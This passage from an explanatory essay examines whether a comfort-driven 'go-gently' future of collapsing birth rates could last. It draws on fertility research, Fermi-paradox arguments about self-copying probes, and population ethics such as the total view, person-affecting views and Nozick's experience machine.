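If the same formula held in the go-gently world, the TFR would rise from 0.1 to 0.4, then 0.7, and pass 2.1 after seven generations. The population would fall from 8 billion to about 5 million before growing again. This calculation is very rough because the formula wasn't designed for such an extreme case, but it suggests that inheritance could prevent extinction without preventing a catastrophic collapse.

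Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, think people put too much faith in inheritance. They give an example in which women in a high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of the children stay, while other women have 0.33 daughters and a quarter of their children switch to the high-fertility way of life. Daughters clearly take after their mothers in this world, but its population shrinks. (It shrinks by only a little over 1% a generation, so halving it would take about fifty generations.)

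They also show that birth rates are falling among the groups that have the most children. The decline appears in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups and found the decline in all of them. Religious Americans still have more children than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s.

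Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also doubts that selection will soon reverse the fall in birth rates. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he points out that it didn't visibly do so during the long declines of Greece and Rome, or over the last few centuries of falling fertility.

These are good reasons to doubt that national birth rates will recover by themselves, but they count less against the objection, which requires only one exceptional group somewhere. Arenberg and colleagues accept that such a group could appear, and the Amish and the Haredim already meet their condition for one.

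### Could the feed win over the holdouts?

OpenConnection's designers could respond to a group that resisted it. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing. Otherwise, the people who resist the existing ones gradually take over the population. People might evolve some resistance over several generations, but a feed that learns from its users could supply new temptations in an afternoon.

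However, it would need Amish users before it could learn what would tempt them. The Haredim are a better test, because the share of Haredi adults using the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, family sizes fell and more young people left the community, so the internet may have had some effect. But the rise in leaving began among people born between 1982 and 1986. Most of them had reached their mid-twenties, the age by which people who leave have usually done so, while most Haredim were still offline. The community also grew by half in the past decade. Any effect the internet had was small compared with the roughly 70% loss that would stop the community's growth.

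A group can also close itself off. About 13% of people from Haredi homes born between 1957 and 1961 left the community, and the share was higher among older generations. From the 1970s the community became more insular and fewer people left.

The basic income might do more than the videos to empty such communities. Leaving Haredi life is expensive now, since families may withdraw their support and Haredi schools teach boys little that employers want. Only 54% of former Haredim are satisfied with their finances, compared with 73% of those who stay. With $1,000 a month and cheap robot-made goods, an unhappy 19-year-old could afford to leave. But the story's UBI also pays more to families with children, which would help parents of eight.

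People who leave a high-fertility group may not completely adopt the majority's way of life, either. Two-thirds of former Haredim still describe themselves as religious or traditional. If leavers had two children each instead of 0.1, the population would recover much sooner than in the table.

### A large family is not a space programme

A minority could outgrow the rest of the population and still not advance physics. The Amish, for example, seem unlikely to do so. In Israel, only 16% of Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) boys take any of the school-leaving exams, compared with 86% of pupils in the state and state-religious schools. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports a warning that Israel's GDP could be 10% lower if Haredim don't integrate.

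But neither group is much like the people in the scenario. Only 54% of Haredi men have a paid job, and many of the others study religious texts full time, partly on state support. They have a purpose that outlasts them and a community that honours it, which is what Jahoda thought unemployed people lacked. Haredim are also more likely to volunteer than other Israeli Jews (40% against 23%). The Amish founded 43 settlements last year, so they are expanding in a modest way. Both groups have long-run ambitions beyond their own comfort, though most of these aren't directed at science or space.

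The minority's descendants may want other things. About 20,000 English Puritans moved to New England in the 1630s and had very large families. They now have millions of descendants, but few live as Puritans, and some became scientists and engineers. Hanson expects similar change if the Amish or Haredim inherit the world. Their success might restore a healthier culture for a time, but he thinks the culture would drift again unless they were better at limiting change than people are now. Such a future could alternate between centuries of growth and centuries of comfortable decline.

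### Could rulers forbid births?

China limited most families to one or two children between 1980 and 2015, using fines, sterilisations and forced abortions. Enforcing the limits took an enormous number of officials, and the birth rate had already more than halved in the 1970s, before the one-child policy began. The owners of the machines in the story could limit births more quietly, by ending the extra payments for children or by having robot nannies discourage children from later having families.

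Rulers would have little reason to suppress such a minority at first, since a community of a few hundred thousand would use almost none of their resources. It would become a problem only after doubling many times, when it might want land, votes or a larger share of what the machines produce, and by then it would be harder to suppress. Rulers who had made their own position permanent could wait and see, but to stop the growth they would still have to decide at some point that they wanted a smaller human population.

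### Leaving Earth

Space settlement needs even fewer people than a recovery in births. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), the Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated what it would take to send self-copying probes to other galaxies. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart over about three decades and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, with the early collectors powering the mining for later ones. The finished swarm would need to collect sunlight for only about six hours to launch probes towards every galaxy they could reach, roughly a hundred million to four billion galaxies depending on the probes' speed.

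Six hours of the Sun's output is roughly 13 billion years of humanity's present energy use, so only someone who already has the swarm could easily power the plan. The plan is relevant to a small group because the group has to design, launch and land only the first machines, which then build the rest of the swarm. Nobody can build such machines today, and a factory that can copy all its own parts, including computer chips, would be very hard to engineer. But it would be a natural development of the story's humanoid robots.

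Even people living on the UBI could begin to fund expansion into space. If 1% of American adults each gave a tenth of their $12,000 a year, they would raise about $3.2 billion annually. At the present price of around $70 million a launch, that would pay for more than forty Falcon 9 launches a year, not including the payloads.

A machine that copies itself also avoids a problem that any ambitious community faces, which is that its children may grow up and change their minds. Its instructions can be copied exactly, so its r in the formula for a group's growth can stay close to 1. One enthusiast could tell an AI to settle the asteroid belt and then die, or lose interest and go back to OpenConnection, and the project would continue. If no people ever followed, this would be human expansion only in a weak sense, but the machines could at least prepare somewhere for people to live.

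A government could easily stop the first attempts. Rocket launches are impossible to hide, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for authorising and supervising what their citizens do in space. In the story, people also rent their robots from a few companies, which could refuse to let the robots build rockets. But every country that can launch rockets would have to cooperate, because a group turned away by one could apply to another.

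They would also have to keep preventing people from leaving. If would-be settlers had a 10% chance of escaping each century, the chance that none had escaped would be 35% after a thousand years and about 0.5% after five thousand. Once self-copying machines were working in the asteroid belt, calling them back would be very difficult. Hanson's warning about drift applies to settlers too, since they could take OpenConnection with them, but many separate colonies would be less likely to all make the same choice than a single planet would be to make it.

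### What would make stagnation last?

The assumption that OpenConnection appeals to everyone is the closest to the story's spirit, but probably the least likely to hold for long. OpenConnection would have to attract most of the children in every high-fertility group, in every generation, and deter everyone who could afford a rocket from launching one. The Haredi figures suggest that even a large change in a community's access to entertainment leaves it far from losing most of its children.

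Loss of capability would hold people back for longer. If nobody understood the machines, and the machines wouldn't teach or obey a small group that wanted to leave Earth, the group couldn't leave. But over a few centuries, a growing population could relearn engineering from books and old equipment, since earlier people worked it out without either. The loss would be permanent only if something kept preventing this.

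That leaves active enforcement, the only one of the three that can deal with exceptions as they appear. Widespread contentment and lost skills would make enforcement easier, because the rulers would have fewer people to watch. But the rulers would have to want stagnation, or at least want nobody to leave, and they would need control over every country for as long as it lasted. The scenario's owners and politicians have no such aim in 2035. Without that aim, their comfortable society might decline for a couple of centuries and lose most of its people, but it would probably not be humanity's final state.

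## Does the silence of the galaxy suggest that civilisations end this way?

If comfort usually ends a civilisation's ambitions, it should have done so on other planets too, and we might see evidence of it in the sky. The galaxy has billions of planets yet shows no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. The physicist Enrico Fermi raised it in 1950, when he asked colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was.

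The question is worth asking because the galaxy is around 10 billion years old, and a civilisation might spread across it in far less time. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, imagined ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and set up colonies, which then send out ships of their own. Colonists would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between trips.

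### Contented aliens

After the story ends, Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues argue from the galaxy's silence. They suspect that life rarely reaches humanity's present level, and that species at this level rarely go on to travel between stars. Either could explain the silence, but they think both together explain it more easily. They also assume that humanity is developing as such species usually do. If that development led to superintelligence, it would probably lead to runaway expansion, and we would have seen the results. So perhaps it leads instead to technology that leaves a species "content and pacified", and humanity will join dozens, or even millions, of others that never travelled between stars.

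The argument depends on superintelligences expanding, and one commenter doubted that they would, suggesting that they might destroy themselves and everything near them through experiments in fundamental physics. One co-author replied that a superintelligence should have the judgement to avoid this and would probably colonise the galaxy. That seems reasonable, but the argument then shows at most that superintelligence is absent, not why. Nuclear war, engineered plagues or starships that don't work would leave the galaxy just as silent as contentment would. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues offered the argument mainly as a reason to doubt forecasts of superintelligence, and AI's results in mathematics this year are much more direct evidence on that question than the galaxy's silence.

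The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, had already suggested that aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blowing themselves up. He thinks this could happen to any species that evolved. Evolution made animals want things that used to lead to descendants, such as sweet food and healthy mates, rather than descendants themselves. Technology can supply sweetness without nutrition and company without friends, usually for less effort than the real thing. It also improves faster than minds can evolve resistance. Miller calls this the Great Temptation, and suspects that most intelligent species give in to it and slowly die out.

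This is a better argument than an analogy with human teenagers, because it gives a reason why aliens with different bodies and customs might end up the same way. But Miller also thinks personality is partly heritable, so some families will resist and their descendants will inherit the Earth. He suggests similar aliens may have inherited a few other planets, and expects the two groups to meet one day.

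With that exception, his theory explains a delay, not a permanent silence. Even if a species took 100,000 years to evolve enough resistance, the delay would be only a hundred-thousandth of the galaxy's age.

### Every species, at every time

If N civilisations reach roughly our level and each independently stays at home with probability q, the chance that all of them stay at home is q^N.

| Civilisations (N) | Chance that all stay at home if q is 99% | q needed for an even chance that all do |
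|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.93% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 99.99993% |

If only ten civilisations have ever existed, the galaxy could easily be quiet because most of them stagnated in comfort. If there have been thousands or millions, as Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues allow for, practically all of them would have to have stagnated to explain the silence.

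Hart objected in 1975 that any explanation based on what aliens want has to hold for every species at every point in its history, which he found implausible. His main example was the "Contemplation Hypothesis", in which advanced civilisations care about spiritual matters and have no interest in space. That might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III didn't visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but they could have lost interest in contemplation by 599,000 BC or in any later millennium. Even if they never did, that wouldn't explain why nobody came from Procyon or Sirius.

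If a contented species had even a 0.1% chance of becoming restless in each thousand years, it would have only about a 0.005% chance of staying at home for ten million years.

This part of the objection applies to the authors' own reading of "go gently", in which people live on without attempting anything, but not to Miller's scenario, in which the aliens die out and so can't change their minds.

AI makes the objection stronger. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) places the turning point at the stage when machines can mine, build and repair things away from their home planet without much help. After that, sending probes takes almost none of a civilisation's resources, and one civilisation could seed a large region with them. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point. The robots in the go-gently story would probably reach it sooner.

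Ivliev also discusses the astrophysicist Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will leave large decisions to AI, which will see no point in expanding for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige but replies that whether expansion is rational depends on a society's goals. A society that cares at all about preserving itself or its knowledge has a reason to keep a backup near another star. One such society would be enough to break the silence if we could detect its probes, but Ivliev expects them to be small and quiet.

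### Could anything stop all of them?

The formula q^N assumes that civilisations succeed or fail independently. If they all face the same unavoidable obstacle, a galaxy with a million civilisations can be as silent as one with ten. Two recent papers propose such obstacles.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes falling birth rates as a way civilisations end. He gives four reasons to expect them in any intelligent species: it will have reached the top of its food chain, where animals tend to have few young; it will have medicine that keeps those young alive; it will invent contraception; and it will become prosperous enough that children have to compete with many other pleasures. Dougan calculates that if humanity's total fertility rate settled at 1.35, fewer than 10,000 people would be left soon after the year 3000. He calls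 this a "quiet, benign extinction event", a phrase that would also describe the darker reading of the go-gently ending.

His four reasons make low birth rates plausible for a typical alien society, but the galaxy would stay silent only if no group within any society were an exception. Dougan's forecast applies one birth rate to the whole world, so it can't show a small group with large families growing to outnumber everyone else. He also predicts that humanity will last nearly a thousand more years, and we would probably have the technology to launch probes for most of that time. Species that live much longer than we do, or that cure ageing, would have even more time.

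Dougan sees that machines are a problem for his theory, since a dying species could leave them behind to expand without it. He answers that machines won't become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop when their last owner dies. His evidence is that conscious machines would already have colonised the universe, and we don't see any. This is close to circular, because he explains the silence by saying that machines stay tools, and then supports that claim with the silence. Machines also don't need to be conscious to keep running, and somebody could launch a self-copying probe centuries before the species died out.

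Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, starts from the laws of physics, which are the same for every civilisation. Under his principle of "radical mundanity", technology levels off everywhere at a stage somewhat beyond ours, without another advance as important as electricity. No civilisation encloses a star to collect its light or runs a beacon for millions of years. He assumes that the galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, the logarithmic midpoint between one and ten billion, and admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary.

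Corbet's aliens are physically able to fill the galaxy, but they stop because of boredom and fear. In his example, their probes advance at a thousandth of the speed of light, which would get them across the galaxy in a little over 100 million years, or about 1% of the galaxy's age. But after a civilisation has met perhaps a hundred others with much the same technology, which takes less than two million years, meeting another no longer seems worth the risk that its self-copying probes will turn dangerous.

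This doesn't fully explain why there are no probes here. If all 100,000 civilisations explored until they had met a hundred others, the average star would be within reach of about a hundred of them. Corbet thinks many would pick up their neighbours' stray radio signals first and never send probes. His argument requires either that there are enough civilisations to bore every explorer or that all of them choose not to send self-copying probes. He accepts that this requirement, to which Hart's objection also applies, is the weakest part of his argument.

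Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, had earlier suggested that the limit is on growth rather than technology. Exponential growth uses up resources, so civilisations can't keep expanding exponentially. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest forecasts, but a civilisation could also fill the galaxy by expanding slowly. Haqq-Misra and Baum estimate that spreading through the galaxy would take between 1 million and 100 million years, and a civilisation that took ten times the upper figure could still have finished by now.

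### Perhaps there was never anyone there

The main rival explanation, and a much simpler one, is that the galaxy may be silent because no other civilisation ever arose in it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the absence of other civilisations seems surprising only because of a mistake in the usual calculation.

That calculation is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets where life begins, and how long civilisations last. People usually put in a single best guess for each factor, as if they were certain of it.

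Sandberg and colleagues use a made-up example to show what goes wrong. Suppose the chance of a civilisation arising at any given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor takes its average value of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it having none would be about 4 in 10^44. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several low values sometimes come up together and make the product tiny. The average is still 100 because other draws produce galaxies with a great many civilisations.

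The real uncertainty is far greater, mostly because nobody knows how life begins. If molecules that copy themselves form easily, life might start on nearly every suitable planet. If one long and very specific molecule must first assemble by chance, life might start on fewer than one planet in 10^50. We can't settle the matter by looking at life on Earth, since anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where life began.

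Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life begins vary over about 200 powers of ten, and used narrower ranges for the other factors. On average, their model has 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but it gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. After accounting for the silence, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy rises to between 53% and 99.6%. The lower figure is based only on a failure to find signals from a sample of nearby stars, and the higher one on nobody having settled here.

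The galaxy's silence is mostly evidence about the past. When a product of several factors is very small, the most likely explanation is that the most uncertain factor is small. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the absence of settlers lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of about 10^37, but hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last. They conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out or whether interstellar travel is impossible.

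### How much should silence change anyone's mind?

Sandberg and colleagues' model assumes that at least 1% of civilisations become detectable, so it rules out the possibility that matters most here, that every civilisation slides into contentment. They say that their conclusion could change if the detectable share were radically uncertain.

One can add the possibility back and make a rough estimate. Their figures imply that, before anyone looks at the sky, there is about a 45% chance that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy. (The absence of settlers raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to 85%, and 38 divided by 85 is about 0.45.) If contentment stopped every civilisation, that chance would be 100%. Finding no settlers therefore multiplies the odds of universal contentment by 100/45, or about 2.2. Someone who had given it a 2% chance should raise that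 to a little over 4%.

Humanity could also go gently for reasons that don't apply to most aliens. If the chance of that is 10%, the silence raises the total probability of a go-gently future from about 12% to 14%. The true increase is probably smaller, because other universal causes, such as starships being impossible, would explain the silence equally well.

This estimate could be far too low if our own existence is evidence that intelligent life is common. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, don't treat it as such evidence, since all observers find that they exist, however rare they are, but they note that the question is still open. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, that one's own existence favours theories with more observers. On that view life is probably common, and the galaxy's silence becomes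 strong evidence that something stops nearly every civilisation after it reaches our stage, though not that the cause is comfort.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, calculated how reliable such an obstacle would have to be. To explain why humanity seems to have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, they suppose that expanding civilisations will eventually fill space and leave no room for latecomers. Their model estimates how rare expanding civilisations are, so quiet ones can be common only if hardly any of them ever expand. For the galaxy to have ever had one other quiet civilisation, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations must expand. For another to be active now, fewer than about 1 in 10 million must expand. If the galaxy has dozens of contented species today, the obstacle must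 be more reliable still.

Finding life elsewhere could change these estimates. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argued that it would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the bleaker our chances probably are from here. If microbes turned out to be common, their rarity could no longer explain the silence. Verendel and Häggström tested this argument mathematically and found that it depends on its starting assumptions. Finding microbes makes our prospects look worse if the chances of life, intelligence and expansion are unrelated, but better if some universes are better than others at producing complex things, so that all three chances rise and fall together.

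Finding another civilisation that used radio but had never left its star would be much stronger evidence for something like the go-gently outcome, and astronomers may soon be able to look for one. Corbet mentions that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a civilisation like ours up to about 650 light-years away. If his 100,000 civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, about ten would be within that distance. Finding none would be harder to interpret because, as *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) points out, a civilisation whose technology changes quickly may give off recognisable signals for only a short time.

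## Would a contented, stagnant future be bad?

Everyone in an alien society that used radio but never left its star might be happy, and we couldn't tell from their radio signals whether they had missed anything important. Philosophers disagree about how much a future loses by staying small, and about whether a life of comfort and amusement is good for the person living it.

### Counting the missing lives

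On the total view in population ethics, the value of a future is the sum of the wellbeing in every life it contains, regardless of who lives those lives or when. A future with twice as many equally happy people is therefore twice as good.

Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10^18 more years of human life. That is 10^16 lives of a hundred years each, or nearly 100,000 times as many people as have ever lived. For a civilisation that settles the reachable universe, his low estimates are 10^34 years of life if people stay biological and 10^54 if most minds run on computers.

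| Future | Lives still to come |
|---|---|
| The birth rate stays at the story's 0.1 children per woman | About 420 million |
| A billion contented people live on Earth at a time, for a billion years | 10^16 |
| Biological people settle the reachable universe | At least 10^32 |
| Minds on computers settle the reachable universe | At least 10^52 |

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war prevents all future generations. The table extends this reasoning to stagnation. A happy Earth would have 10^16 more lives than extinction, but nearly 10^32 fewer than a settled universe. On the total view, a stagnant paradise is therefore hardly better than extinction.

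That applies only if the stagnation is permanent. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives would be lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would forgo more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would waste almost none of the total, while a catastrophe could waste all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

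At that rate, two centuries of stagnation would do as much harm as raising existential risk by 0.00002 percentage points. A fast-growing minority might need about two centuries to repopulate an emptying world. A total utilitarian could therefore worry little about a go-gently period that ended, and might even welcome it if a calm century made war or engineered plagues less likely.

People can also regret the scenario without counting lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who based part of ethics on a commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". These include the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren of their own. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty, and that the shape of history matters as well as how well people live at any one time. His view explains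 why the story's list of regrets is sad much better than the arithmetic does, since few people mourn 10^32 strangers but many would be sorry if nobody ever finished physics. It's less clear that someone born in 2030 owes loyalty to a project she never joined. A woman who closes her grandfather's shop to do something else may disappoint her family, but she hasn't obviously wronged anyone.

### Between worthless and wonderful

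Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule works well if nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or extremely good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, argues that they probably aren't.

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, counting a catastrophe as zero. An action that changes these from P₁ and K₁ to P₂ and K₂ improves the expected value of the future by

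(P₂ − P₁)K₁ + P₂(K₂ − K₁).

The first term is the benefit of making survival more likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving future better. Forethought's example is a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but permanently make civilisation 5% worse. If a good future scores 100, the government adds 1 point through safety and subtracts 5 through lost freedom and diversity, but it would still be the right choice under Maxipok.

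On this approach, a go-gently future could be a partial loss. Different groups might divide up the stars, with some using their share well and others doing nothing with theirs. If lively societies ended up with a tenth of the resources, the future might have about a tenth of the value it could have had. Raising that to a fifth would be a huge improvement, whether or not anyone called the original outcome a catastrophe. The division might also be hard to change later. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that whoever holds a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker because of the distances. If people spent a century on OpenConnection while a few companies claimed the nearby stars, they might become restless too late to get a share.

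Value might also have a ceiling, so a future could be nearly as good as possible without being enormous. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and with science still advancing. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This is a very good reason to distrust the arithmetic of the total view, on which people should be willing to make a similar bet even against a happy Earth that lasts a billion years. A 0.1% chance of 10^32 lives is worth 10^29 lives on average, and the happy Earth contains only 10^16.

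A ceiling causes other problems, though. How much good an action does today would depend on how happy ancient Egyptians or aliens in another galaxy were, because their happiness would also count toward the ceiling. Suffering doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. If only happiness has a limit, even a minute chance of a universe full of suffering could outweigh everything good about humanity's survival. A ceiling also wouldn't make the go-gently ending nearly ideal, because the common-sense utopia has many cultures, real choices and far more people.

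### Does anyone lose?

Many people reject the total view because they don't think anyone has a duty to create happy people. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) pointed out that unborn people aren't a special kind of people waiting for a life, so nobody misses out if a couple decide against having a child. Narveson's famous slogan is that "we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Philosophers call such views person-affecting, because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

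On such a view, the absence of the lives in the table harms no one. *Astronomical Waste* estimates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from the average person alive, which makes it a terrible disaster, whereas a gentle decline in births would take nothing from them. But Bostrom adds that if medicine conquers ageing soon enough, some people alive now might survive until the stars are settled, and perhaps live for billions of years with greatly expanded minds. He thought it unwise to put the chance of this below 1%. In the go-gently story, treatments for ageing are close by 2035, so its viewers may be giving up a great deal themselves, if such a life would be better for them than an equally long one at home.

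A simple person-affecting view has trouble explaining why it is wrong to create a miserable life. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a button that would create Zeke, whose life would contain 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Pressing it is clearly wrong, but as the Center for Reducing Suffering points out, it's hard to explain why if merely possible people don't count. Most defenders of the view therefore accept an asymmetry, in which people must not create miserable lives but needn't create happy ones. Frick (2014) defends this asymmetry in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. One can compare it to promising, since people should keep the promises they make but have no reason to make extra promises just to keep them.

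The asymmetry may imply that it would be best for nobody to have children. Any large population will include some people whose lives are miserable, and on this view their misery counts against creating the population, while everyone else's happiness doesn't count in favour. The story's collapse in births would then be an improvement on the present, which most people who like Narveson's slogan would find hard to believe.

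In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Elliott Thornley argues that every version of the person-affecting view has serious problems. Suppose a couple can have either a child with a barely good life or a different child with a wonderful one. On narrow versions, choosing the worse life harms nobody, because that child would otherwise not exist. On wide versions, the choice is wrong, but a difficulty arises when the couple make two separate decisions, first to have the less fortunate child and later not to have the other. Each decision seems permissible, yet together they have the same result as the choice that wide versions rule out. *It's Good to Create Happy People* objects more simply that love and friendship are good, so it is good to bring more of them into the world.

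Because this dispute is unresolved, some people in the effective altruism movement want to discuss stagnation separately from extinction. Almost every moral theory condemns killing everyone, whereas a comfortable plateau looks terrible mainly on theories that favour creating as many good lives as possible. Grouping the two together as "existential risks" may therefore make the case against extinction look more controversial than it is. Separating them is sensible, although Adams's view shows that stagnation can also trouble people who have no interest in maximising the population.

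### Staying at home to avoid suffering

If settling space would spread suffering, it might be better for a species to stay at home. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, puts the chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth. Scientists with vast computers might simulate evolution, wars or whole societies in enough detail that the simulated creatures could suffer. Useful programs might feel something like pain, and their owners might run them anyway.

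Tomasik also considers whether aliens would cause more suffering than humans if humans stayed at home. Suppose that human settlement under humane values would cause half as much suffering as alien settlement, and that humane values have an even chance of staying in control. On average, human settlement would then cause three-quarters as much suffering as alien settlement. It would reduce suffering only if aliens had more than a 75% chance of settling the region otherwise. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that we may well be alone in the observable universe, which makes so high a chance look unlikely.

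In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher discusses a related argument by Phil Torres. Torres fears catastrophic wars between space colonies and wrote of delaying settlement that "the longer the delay, the better". Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres's picture is mostly wrong, and that taking it too seriously could prevent people from flourishing in space.

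These worries are important, but they support caution more than they support the go-gently ending. Tomasik's 70% covers only suffering, not happiness, and he advises those who share his concern to bargain with would-be settlers for safeguards instead of trying to stop them. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, argues against starting any irreversible settlement now, partly because it can be done more safely later. A society that has permanently lost interest isn't postponing settlement, and its people would also be poorly placed to prevent suffering if their machines went into space without them.

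### The experience machine

A small future could still be good if the lives in it were good. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which he introduced in 1974 and revised in 1989, is the best-known test of whether pleasant experiences are enough for a good life. In the later version, a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you, for the rest of your life. You won't remember plugging in. Other people can use the machine too, so nobody needs you outside.

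Most people refuse to enter the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a 2014 study by Dan Weijers in which 84% of participants turned down the 1974 version. For decades philosophers took this reaction as nearly conclusive evidence against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism were true, people would be much better off in the machine.

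But people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study ignored the rules of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others may have preferred to leave things as they were, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13% when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when told they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

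If most people valued reality above comfort, many more people in the first and third groups should have left. But each group had only about 24 students, and status quo bias isn't the only possible explanation. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people might rationally want to keep the friends and home they know. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still favours status quo bias, along with a dislike of risk.

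Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested the importance of friends more directly. He asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for themselves to accept an offer to enter a machine permanently, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% said they should accept. This fits the go-gently story uncomfortably well, since someone who would ignore OpenConnection while her friends were around might give in once they had all disappeared into it.

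A newer version of the thought experiment avoids status quo bias by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. One person really writes a novel and makes discoveries, and the other only seems to, inside a machine. Most people think the real life is better. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that this judgement may be about morality, since real discoveries help others and imaginary ones don't. In the main experiment on this version, over 90% chose the real life, but participants couldn't answer that the two were equally good, so the result is very weak evidence for that preference.

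The experiments weaken Nozick's argument, but they don't show that reality is worthless. OpenConnection also offers much less than Nozick's machine, which would make its user believe she had really climbed a mountain. People using OpenConnection know they are on the sofa. Weijers's version of the machine even included grief and striving for goals. A person could accept that machine and still think a life of watching clips would be a poor one.

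### Three accounts of a good life

| Account | A life goes well if | How a contented OpenConnection user is doing | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | It contains much more pleasure than pain | Fairly well, though richer pleasures may be possible | It makes a deceived life as good as a real one that feels the same |
| Desire-based | The person gets what they want | Well, if they want to live like this and don't merely want the next clip | It approves of almost any life that somebody wants |
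| Achievement-based | The person succeeds at difficult and worthwhile things | Badly | It seems harsh on easy, affectionate lives |

Raising a child well is an achievement because it is difficult and worthwhile, and most people who have ever lived achieved something of that kind. In the story's 2035, only about a third of parents put serious effort into raising their children well. The scenario therefore looks bad on an achievement-based account, even if one gives no weight to advances in physics or space exploration.

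Hedonists could also object to comfortable stagnation. Bostrom's possible failures include a future full of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. A system can hold people's attention without giving them much pleasure, as when someone scrolls for an hour without enjoying it.

### Purpose when machines do everything better

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would live for if AI went extremely well. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* describes two stages of such a future. The first is post-scarcity. In the second, which Bostrom calls "post-instrumental", machines also do things that people might expect to keep for themselves, such as bringing up children. People would have no practical reason to do anything, because a machine could always get the result with less trouble.

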